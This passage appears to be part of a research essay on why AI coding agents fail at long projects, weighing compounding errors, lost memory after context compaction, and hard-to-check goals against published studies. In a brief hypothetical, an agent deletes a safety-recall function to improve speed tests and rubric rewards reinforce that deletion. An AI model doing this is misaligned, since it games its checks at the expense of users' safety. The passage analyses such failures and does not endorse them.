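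The 32% average is misleading for someone with one particular 40-hour project, because the agent's chance of success is 63% if the project is the easy kind and 0.1% if it is the hard kind.

### Does the risk change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the half-life formula:

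P(success) = 2^(−(t/h₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k equals 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a k of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours and a 24% chance of completing a 40-hour task. A k of 0.37 gives an 80% horizon of 34 minutes and a 34% chance of completing the 40-hour task. People with the same 50% horizon as agents would therefore be less reliable on tasks shorter than that horizon and more reliable on longer ones.

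But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also push k below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the type of curve METR uses is compatible with a constant hazard rate on every task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard rate that rises during each task. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

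Zhao solves this by using METR's repeated runs. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of succeeding in both of two runs of a 12-hour task equals the probability of succeeding in one run of an equally difficult 24-hour task. In the invented mixture, both probabilities are 39%. If the rate falls during a task, later hours are safer than early ones, so a single task has to be more than twice as long to be as risky as the two runs. If the rate rises, it can be less than twice as long.

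In METR's current suite, the matching task was typically only about 1.4 times as long for frontier models. No model in either suite showed clear evidence of a falling rate, and the results for all five frontier models in the original suite pointed to a rising one. In the current suite, the evidence for a rising rate disappears if one keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on.

If early mistakes cause later ones, one would expect the rate to rise. However, Zhao points out that the results would look the same if the difficulty of tasks for an AI grew faster than the time people need to do them. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

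### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which length was the only difficulty. Each model had a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. On every turn it received one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so the simple formula, which assumes constant accuracy, was too optimistic.

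To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the text was not their main problem. They made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not prevent this. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another error is a likely continuation when the text is already full of them.

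Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning. Deleting the history also helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Leading agents now use reasoning models, so this form of compounding is probably less important than it was in 2025.

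Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. When models had to do all the additions in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 9,750 additions. This is far more reliable than any agent is per minute of engineering work, which suggests that the ability to carry out simple steps does not limit agents on real projects.

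Parts of a job also become less reliable at different rates, which a single accuracy figure for every step hides. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models made more errors in recognizing repeated records as runs got longer, but none in keeping a count. When the researchers inserted irrelevant text before each step, the count failed in every run.

### Agents that extend their own code

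Adding numbers is a poor proxy for a software project, where early decisions limit what is easy to do later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programs that agents have to build and then repeatedly extend, in 196 stages altogether. One program is a code search tool that at first has to search only Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, matching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it. Each stage starts a new session in which the agent sees its earlier code but not the tests or the conversation that produced the code.

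None of the 15 models completed every stage of any program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of stages. Without the tests carried over from earlier stages, the figure was 28.1%, so broken earlier features account for part of the shortfall. But the lack of complete programs is weak evidence of compounding. With between five and six stages per program and an independent 28.1% chance of passing each one, a model would complete only about one program in a thousand.

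The code also got worse. In 77% of the sequences, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. That share rose in only 53% of 473 human-run projects, and it rose more slowly. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents which bad habits to avoid, the code started out cleaner but usually declined at the same pace, and the agents passed slightly fewer tests.

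Agents also lose working features in task sequences drawn from real projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 larger pieces of work from the histories of seven open-source projects. Scores fell from more than 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier work. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them.

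However, later stages may simply be harder, and neither benchmark can fully separate that from the effect of inherited code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two by giving agents each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier code. The study covers sequences of three changes in 50 Python projects, with five agent systems and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

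Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third, as expected if errors compound. It was 14 points when all earlier features also had to work. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed some earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything working.

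But the disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. Agents then did 2.7 points better with that code than with the developers' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Most of the disadvantage therefore came from specific unfixed faults, and there was no sign that working agent code was generally harder to extend.

The results also show why multiplying success rates can mislead. One of the systems, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, solved 52% of first changes, 46% of second changes and 56% of third changes when working on its own code. If these successes were independent, it would have completed all three changes in 13% of sequences. It completed 24%, even though earlier features also had to keep working. Its successes were probably concentrated in the easier projects, just as the successes METR measured were concentrated in the easier tasks.

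### Repairing errors before they spread

The low repair rate in this study is weak evidence of how well agents can repair faults they know about, because the agents never saw the failing tests and nobody asked them to fix the old faults. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests pass before they treat a change as finished, which is normal practice in a well-run project.

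Recovery changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps, and tests or reviewers catch a share r of those errors in time for the agent to repair them. Only the remaining errors are fatal, so the 50% length becomes approximately:

n₅₀ = 0.69 / (e · (1 − r))

With an error rate of 1% and no checks, this gives 69 steps. If checks catch 90% of the errors, the agent can do 693 steps, as many as it could with an error rate of 0.1% and no checks. If they catch 99%, it can do about 6,900. A good test suite can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete by as much as a far more accurate model would.

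Even with a 99.9% chance of translating each of the Bun port's 1,448 files correctly, agents would have had only a 23% chance of getting them all right. Their first draft was far less accurate than that, and the port succeeded only because they could find and fix most of the faults.

Models differ in how well they recover from errors. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found only a partial correlation between this ability and the length of the task chains a model could complete. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains. In the study by Deng and colleagues, agents sustained their progress better if they explored the code first and checked their work with tests, whereas blind trial and error made them fail sooner.

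Checks miss some errors, which limits recovery. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of selected functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the projects' existing tests, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the rewritten code and on the human original. Agents usually did worse on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points, but did equally well or better in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

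Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the original tests had not caught. This seems to conflict with the finding that agent code is harmless once it passes earlier tests. The models in Patel and colleagues' study were older, and some of its tasks involved larger changes than the typical 17 lines in the other study. Tests can also be more thorough in some projects than in others, so passing them doesn't always mean the code is sound.

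Compounding is therefore most convincing as an explanation when errors stay hidden. In the search-engine project, an agent might have deleted the function that put safety recalls first. Results on every speed test would have improved, and the agent could have spent the next five days building on the mistake without failing a test.

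## Missing memory as an explanation

An agent might delete the safety-recall function because it has forgotten the rule behind it. For example, a colleague explained the rule on day two, but by day five the explanation has dropped out of the context window. Or the agent may never have known the rule, which people at the company pick up over months of working there. Better notes would help only if someone had told the agent the rule.

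Tests from 2026 suggest that forgetting only slightly hurts the best agents' performance on coding tasks with a fixed goal, because most of what they need is still in the project's files. A lack of inside knowledge may hurt it more, but METR's comparison of insiders and newcomers covers only four small issues.

### When the context window fills

Engineers measure a context window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Several leading models can take in about a million tokens. Scaffolds usually start a process called compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The scaffold prompts the model to summarize its work, discards the old conversation and starts a new one from the summary.

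Suppose the agent writes in its summary that the re-sorting function takes a third of the waiting time, but leaves out why the function exists. After compaction it sees a slow function with no apparent purpose, just as the engineer did before lunch on day two. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he often saw Claude Code reverse a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it.

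A better prompt can't fully prevent a summary from losing important details. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. An agent that has only the summary can't tell which history it came from, even if one of them contained a rule that should change its next step. To be sure of keeping the right details, the model would have to know in advance which ones will matter.

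Some scaffolds also replace the output of old commands with a placeholder. The agent can usually run a command again, but repeating an overnight training run takes another night.

Notes that an agent saves in files survive compaction. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that in Cline and Gemini CLI, two coding agents, the model writes its own lasting instructions, while in OpenAI's Codex CLI a background process extracts memories from past work. Five other agents keep no memory between tasks. Notes help only if the agent records the right things, keeps the notes current and reads them later. If it wrote "we are building a cache" on day three and then switched to a ranking model, it could later read the old note and go back to the wrong design.

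A new session starts with only the files and any instructions that come with them. The code shows what the agent built, but usually not what it tried and abandoned, so a new session may repeat a failed experiment.

An agent that delegates work has to pass on what the other agents need. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 sent helper agents to collect quiz details from a course website without giving them the tools to read it. The helpers found nothing, and the model had to do the work itself after wasting much of its context. On the longer tasks in that study, Opus 4.5 succeeded 26.7% of the time in a scaffold that encouraged delegation and 34.0% in a simple one. The Bun port reduced this problem with a written guide that every agent could consult.

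### Losing track of text that still fits

Agents can also lose track of material that is still in the context window. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 15 office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. They kept the instructions the same and increased the data from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96% of runs at 8,000 tokens and 34% at 128,000. It succeeded in 14.7% at 256,000 tokens, which was more than its context window could hold.

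In one run, an agent looked at the first 100 products in a catalog of more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped. In another, it correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote down 2.46. But the decline isn't purely a loss of memory, because more data also means more work, which gives an agent more chances to make an error even if it remembers everything.

The researchers then tried several remedies at 128,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

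| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Memory tool (files the model can write and read) | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Calling tools through a script | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Each figure is based on 75 runs, so the memory tool's gain for GPT-5.2 amounts to four runs. Scripts helped all three models. A script can go through every page of a catalog and return only the products that qualify, so the model has less to read and is less likely to stop early.

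In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question, which lengthened the input without changing the task. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model could still repeat 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space and when the researchers hid the filler from the model.

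*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is the cause. On a lookup task, four of five small models stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and one of them did so with up to 32,000. Adding one statement giving a rival answer made the loss 9 to 110 times larger. In one case, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points while leaving it visible did not lower it at all, which undermines that part of Du and colleagues' evidence. But looking up a value is easier than solving a problem with it, so both findings could be right.

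A coding agent's context contains many competing statements, which may include three versions of the same function and test results from before and after a fix. If this competition is the main problem, a summary that keeps only the current version could help the agent. How much to summarize seems to depend on the model. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), stronger agents did better with more of the original text and weaker ones with short summaries.

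### Continuing a coding task from a summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much compaction reduces agents' performance. They interrupted agents partway through tasks that the agents had solved in all three attempts. They then had one of twelve models summarize the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from that summary. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

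The agents finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve summarizers. Agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions when a summary left out earlier progress, and to stop too early when it presented a tentative finding as settled.

Web research suffered more the later the interruption came, with success falling from 52.9% to 34.6%. Coding suffered less. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast by where the progress is stored, since search findings exist only in the conversation while code is saved in files. To check this, they also had agents continue coding tasks without any history:

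| Point of interruption | Original code, no history | Agent's saved code, no history | Saved code and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the 75% point, the saved code added 56 percentage points and the summary added another 14, so the files largely served the purpose of memory.

The test is harsher than normal use. The coding histories averaged 8,800 tokens, which no ordinary scaffold would need to compact. An agent also failed if it needed one extra action, and some runs would probably have failed under that action limit even with the full history.

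Salle and colleagues used much longer tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and post-training small models. They varied the amount of text that could build up before compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their history an average of 15 to 28 times per run at the lower setting, and two times or fewer at the higher one. If forgetting were a major cause of failure, the lower setting should have produced much worse results.

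Higher token settings raised scores for only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window than the others. It scored 38% on the research papers at the lower setting and about 60% with 260,000 tokens or more. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The study is small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each setup, but it is closer to multi-day work than a test with 8,800 tokens.

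Scores don't measure everything an agent can forget. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The first summary therefore lost about a third of the rules, while later summaries lost only about 7% of the remaining rules per round, so the first compaction seems to be the most dangerous.

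In real users' sessions, agents' summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reconstruct what it was building from the code, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing module" may exist only in the conversation. Benchmarks rarely contain many such instructions, so they probably understate how much forgetting harms work on a real team.

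### Records that agents don't use

If forgetting were the main problem, a complete record should help. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This made little difference to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, falling from 38% to about 24% on the research papers.

One possible reason is that agents don't search their memory. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent didn't search its memory store once in 114 turns, even though the store already held facts relevant to its task and the agent had the tools and instructions to search it. A scaffold can insert the right memory automatically, but in *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), reminding a small coding agent of its last finding made no measurable difference.

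*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether memory from earlier tasks in the same project helps models, using 111 coding tasks from 90 projects. For each task, the researchers found a lesson from past work that had helped a reference model, then gave it to five other models. Success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and all five 95% confidence intervals included zero. However, every model took fewer steps with the lessons.

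The study also let four existing memory systems choose what to supply to three of the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, agents did no better than without memory. The systems usually found relevant history but presented it badly. On one task, where a useful lesson took five lines, one system supplied 334 lines about a different issue, and a model that had passed all four runs without help then failed all four. Deleting random lines from such records helped about as much as deleting the misleading instructions, so their length was a large part of the problem.

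That study included no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and each task was a single change rather than a week-long project. Longer projects have more history worth remembering, so good memory could matter more in them.

### What METR's maintainers knew

Even an agent that forgot nothing would start a project without what the maintainers know. The usual evidence for how much this matters is METR's finding that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on issues from METR's own code. The paper by Kwa and colleagues gives times for both groups on four issues:

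| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Statistical reweighting | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The reported range is correct but probably understates the gap on the reweighting issue, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could merge it. The contractor worked on a slightly different version of the two-part issue.

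The ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. The data therefore fit a fixed start-up delay of about 80 minutes at least as well as a constant multiple. The two explanations imply very different times for long projects. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is 40 hours. A maintainer would finish a job that takes a contractor that long in two to eight hours if maintainers are always 5 to 18 times as fast, but would need almost 39 hours if contractors only lose 80 minutes at the start.

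Kwa and colleagues have a little evidence on longer tasks. They timed contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified. Other people had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors between 8 and 84 minutes, and two estimated at one to four hours took them two to three hours. The disadvantage of being new to the code seems to shrink as tasks get longer, though the sample includes only two long tasks.

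A large project also has more code to learn and more unwritten rules, so its start-up time should be well above 80 minutes. However, METR designed the tasks behind its horizons to need little background, so the gap should be smaller on them than on its internal issues. A 40-hour horizon therefore probably corresponds to more than two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, but four small issues are not enough to estimate how much more.

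The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers', but contractor times are only a rough measure of how hard a job is for an agent, because contractors and agents had trouble with different things. Contractors had to look up tools and statistical methods, while the models, the newest of which was o1, knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of the models managed to add the comments to ten files, a job that took a maintainer five minutes.

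### Learning on the job

Patel argues in his essay that models are less useful than their skills suggest because they don't improve with practice as people do. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. After more than 100 hours of building AI tools for his podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as picking clips to post. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked.

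He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. A model can pick up his style partway through a session, but loses it when the session ends. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that most jobs need skills specific to one company, which would be hard to build into a model in advance.

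Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the opposing view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said a new engineer might take six months to understand a codebase, but a model can do it by reading the code into its context. He thinks a million tokens can hold days' worth of human learning, and he said he rarely hears customers complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their code. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code is an external memory, which most jobs lack.

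For software projects, that reply concedes a lot. OpenAI's agents already repair faults in its private systems, so written records can replace at least some experience. But Amodei's argument covers only what someone has written down. The search engine's code doesn't explain the safety-recall rule, so an agent could read all 60,000 lines without finding it. Unwritten knowledge of this kind was one reason AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's 2025 trial.

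Longer contexts could hold chat messages, meeting transcripts and old reviews as well as code. If a million tokens correspond to one working week, six months of experience would need about 26 million. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. But agents would also have to use that text well, and the tests with rival statements suggest that this is harder than storing it. A search tool could select the relevant parts if the agent realizes there is something to look for.

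The disagreement is also about how much continual learning matters. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that AI can keep progressing on its current path without it. METR's results support this for self-contained tasks, since horizons have grown from an hour to a working week even though the agents start each task afresh. The results are weak evidence against Patel, whose argument concerns jobs where a person's usefulness comes mostly from background knowledge.

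Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job by 2032 as well as a person does. Amodei thought there was a good chance that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two.

### Testing with a perfect project history

Forgetting and compounding errors are hard to tell apart because both get worse as a project goes on. To separate them, an experiment could stop agents halfway through a long project they usually fail and change one thing for each group. Some agents would keep their code but get a perfect project history in place of their summary. Others would keep their summary but get a copy of their code in which a person had fixed every fault.

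If most of the failing projects succeeded once agents had the history, missing memory would be the main cause. If agents still failed with the history but succeeded with the repaired code, the cause would be errors they had already made. If neither change helped, the cause would be something else, such as the agents' judgment or an unclear goal.

The history would have to be short and accurate, because a full log would bring back the problems of long contexts and could mislead some models with their own earlier mistakes. It also couldn't list the faults in the current code, or it would be a bug report. Researchers could write one version with only what the agent had already seen and another that added what the maintainers know. Any difference between the results would show how much the agent's work suffered because it never had that knowledge.

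Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Pan and colleagues changed the starting code, and agents did modestly better when they started from the developers' version. *VibeMemBench* changed the memory, and even the largest gains removed only about 15% of the failures. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stopped agents at the same decision point and compared their next actions when they had a summary and when they had fuller records. Recent events influenced the agents' choices less once summarized, but the study couldn't fully separate missing information from poor use of the information that remained.

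On current evidence, missing memory explains only a small part of the failures on well-specified coding tasks. It could explain much more on a real team, where people mention important rules once in conversation or never. But even with a perfect history of the search-engine project, the agent couldn't have known on day one what "worse" results meant, because nobody had decided yet.

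## Messy goals and slow feedback as an explanation

The third explanation is that agents fail at long projects mainly because success is hard to check, and much less because the projects are long. For example, if a manager says only that search results are "worse", it is hard to check whether an agent has fixed them. METR's 2025 data give this explanation some support, since agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But agents improved equally fast on both, and a later analysis of newer models found almost no link between how easy a task is to check and how well agents do on it.

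### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that they expected to make real work harder for agents. Several of these features make it harder for the agent to check its work. It may have no way to test its answer before submitting it, not know exactly what the scoring rewards, or be unable to tell whether its own change caused an effect. Other features have little to do with checking, such as mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes during the work, and opponents that exploit weak play.

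The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest tasks in the suite were less messy than ordinary research.

Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, compared with the rate expected from the task's length. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task of average messiness, one more point lowers its success rate to 42%. Making the task one and a half times as long would have about the same effect, given how steep METR's curves were at the time. On a task of the original length with 8 points, the rate would be 11%. Human times already include the extra time people need on messy tasks, so the drop measures how much more messiness hurts agents than people.

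METR acknowledges that this estimate may be too high, because it chose features it expected to trouble current models. The score also adds up all 16 features, so it can't show how much of the drop came from poor feedback.

Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are more realistic. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains the low pass rates.

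### One clean issue and one messy one

Two of the issues from METR's own code took contractors similar times, 81 and 113 minutes. The less messy one is a missing-file error, and its bug report includes the error message and the exact command that failed. An agent can rerun the command after each attempted fix, and if the error no longer appears, the fix is probably complete.

The reweighting issue is the messy one. Its one-sentence description states that METR's bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data) does not reweight runs. An agent has to work out for itself what the weights should be. The program already runs without errors, and the wrong weights would still produce plausible numbers.

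METR's maintainers graded each solution from 0 to 1. On the clean issue, GPT-4o averaged 0.35, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45 and o1 0.875. On the messy issue, all three scored zero on every attempt. However, the contractor's solution to the messy issue earned only 0.25, so that issue may simply be harder.

In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues took an existing task, finding a fact in a collection of documents, and made it messier. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer named the report that contained the answer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. The increase may be partly chance, but it shows that a change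 can make a task messier for people without making it harder for an agent.

### Training on work that a program can grade

The usual explanation for agents' trouble with messy work starts with how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this method requires a verifiable right answer. Tests can supply the score in programming, and a known answer or a proof checker can supply it in mathematics.

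Scoring the quality of a design or the choice of experiments takes much longer than running tests. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each. If the tests take a minute per attempt, 100 machines can grade all 80,000 attempts in less than a day. A maintainer who needs half an hour to review each attempt would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years.

The score may also arrive too late. A good design shows its value a year later, when someone has to change the code. A promising experiment may take months and then fail through bad luck. The outcome of a whole project also doesn't show which of its hundreds of decisions were good. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

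A model trained this way should become good at passing tests, while qualities that the tests don't measure improve more slowly. That would explain why maintainers rejected so much code that passed.

The pace of progress fits this account fairly well. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A program can grade WeirdML too, so automatic grading alone isn't enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on WeirdML's setup, in which models have no external tools.

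### Working without an error message

Poor feedback can also hurt an agent's performance while it works, regardless of how its developer trained it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length in METR's original suite required the agent to work out a hidden function when every test of a guess was costly.

Kwa and colleagues also sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that hadn't worked, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and often submitted an answer without checking it or reading all the relevant material. So o1 responded much better to visible failures, but still often stopped when it had no sign that its answer was wrong. The comparison is rough because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

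Models also tended to guess how an unfamiliar interface worked and to read its documentation only after an error. This is inefficient but harmless if every wrong guess causes an error. Some mistakes don't, however. For example, deleting the function that put safety recalls first would not have caused an error.

People who review the agent's work face the same difficulty, and delegation stops saving time when checking takes too long. If a reviewer can only check a 40-hour analysis by spending 36 hours redoing it, delegation saves time only if the agent is right more than 90% of the time. If a script could reliably check the analysis in a minute, delegation would save time even if the agent nearly always failed.

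### Newer models on METR's tasks

If feedback matters this much, it should help predict which of METR's tasks newer models can do. To test this, a researcher had GPT-5.4 grade each task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could improve the score in small steps, and whether known methods were enough. The researcher then compared how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on each task with the rate their time horizons predicted.

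None of the features related to checking had a significant effect in the expected direction. Agents did slightly better on tasks that known methods could solve, but the difference was barely significant on one of three measures and not significant on the other two.

This is weak evidence against the explanation as it applies to real projects. A program grades nearly all of METR's tasks, so the analysis compares easily checked work with work that is only a little harder to check. The uncertainty was also large, and GPT-5.4's yes-or-no grades describe tasks only crudely. But the result makes METR's older finding less convincing, because the same suite no longer shows a clear effect.

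### Grading guides instead of tests

If agents do badly on messy work because they lack a training signal, a better signal should help. One candidate is a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that ordinary training on correct answers is the special case with a single criterion.

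A rubric for the search-engine project might give four points for halving the waiting time, three for keeping the results as accurate as in March, two for instructions for whoever is on call, and one for adding no new libraries. The engineer's first submission met only the first two criteria, so it would have earned 0.7, while a test of only speed and accuracy would have given it full marks.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes an experiment that used checkable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone. This suggests that a lack of automatic tests doesn't rule out training. But answering a question is much simpler than a week of engineering, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about long projects.

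Rubrics also reward only what their writers thought of. The example has no criterion for safety recalls, so an agent that deleted the recall function would also earn 0.7, and training would make the deletion more likely. Someone who knew the recall rule could easily add a criterion for it. A rubric for choosing between a cache and a new ranking model is harder to write, because the right choice depends on who will maintain the system next year.

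### Whether progress carries over

The main objection is that skills learned on work a program can grade may also help with work it can't. Both kinds require reading code, finding faults and planning a sequence of changes. METR's data support this objection. On tasks of less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. If training had helped only with clean tasks, the messier half should have improved less.

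Agents may also learn to make vague goals checkable. The engineer did this on the first day by marking the right manual for 200 old searches and agreeing on a target with her manager. After that, much of her work resembled a test task. An agent that could do the same could use everything it had learned from tests. But it would get no feedback at the time on whether it had chosen the right measure, and a bad choice could misdirect the next five days of work.

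The METR result covers a limited range, because no task scored above 8. It is good evidence that progress carried over to slightly messy work, but much weaker evidence about choosing a research direction. The improved ratings of AI-designed evaluations suggest that some progress carries over to judgment too. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

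Company records also don't show whether messy goals and slow feedback explain agents' weaker results on real work. Naam attributes the gap between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal data to the messiness of real work. But OpenAI's agents did worst on serving code, much of which tests can check. Other differences between the jobs, such as their length or the knowledge they require, could matter more.

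### Separating messiness from length

Long projects are usually messy too, so the effects of length and messiness are hard to separate. METR's suite had very few short tasks with high messiness scores. Its correction for length also relies on human completion times that leave out failed attempts, which METR thinks makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Since the messy tasks are mostly long, some of the apparent effect of messiness may be an effect of length. Part of the fall in success on METR's longer tasks may also be due to their messiness.

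The three explanations do make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Change | If errors compound | If memory is missing | If goals are hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a clean task longer | Success falls | Success falls once the history no longer fits | Little change |
| Make a short task's goal vague | Little change | Little change if the agent has all the background | Success falls |
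| Supply a perfect project history | Little change | Success rises | Little change |
| Add a reliable score during the work | Success rises if the score exposes errors | Little change | Success rises |
| Train on projects graded by experts | Rises only if agents make or leave fewer errors | Little change | Success rises |

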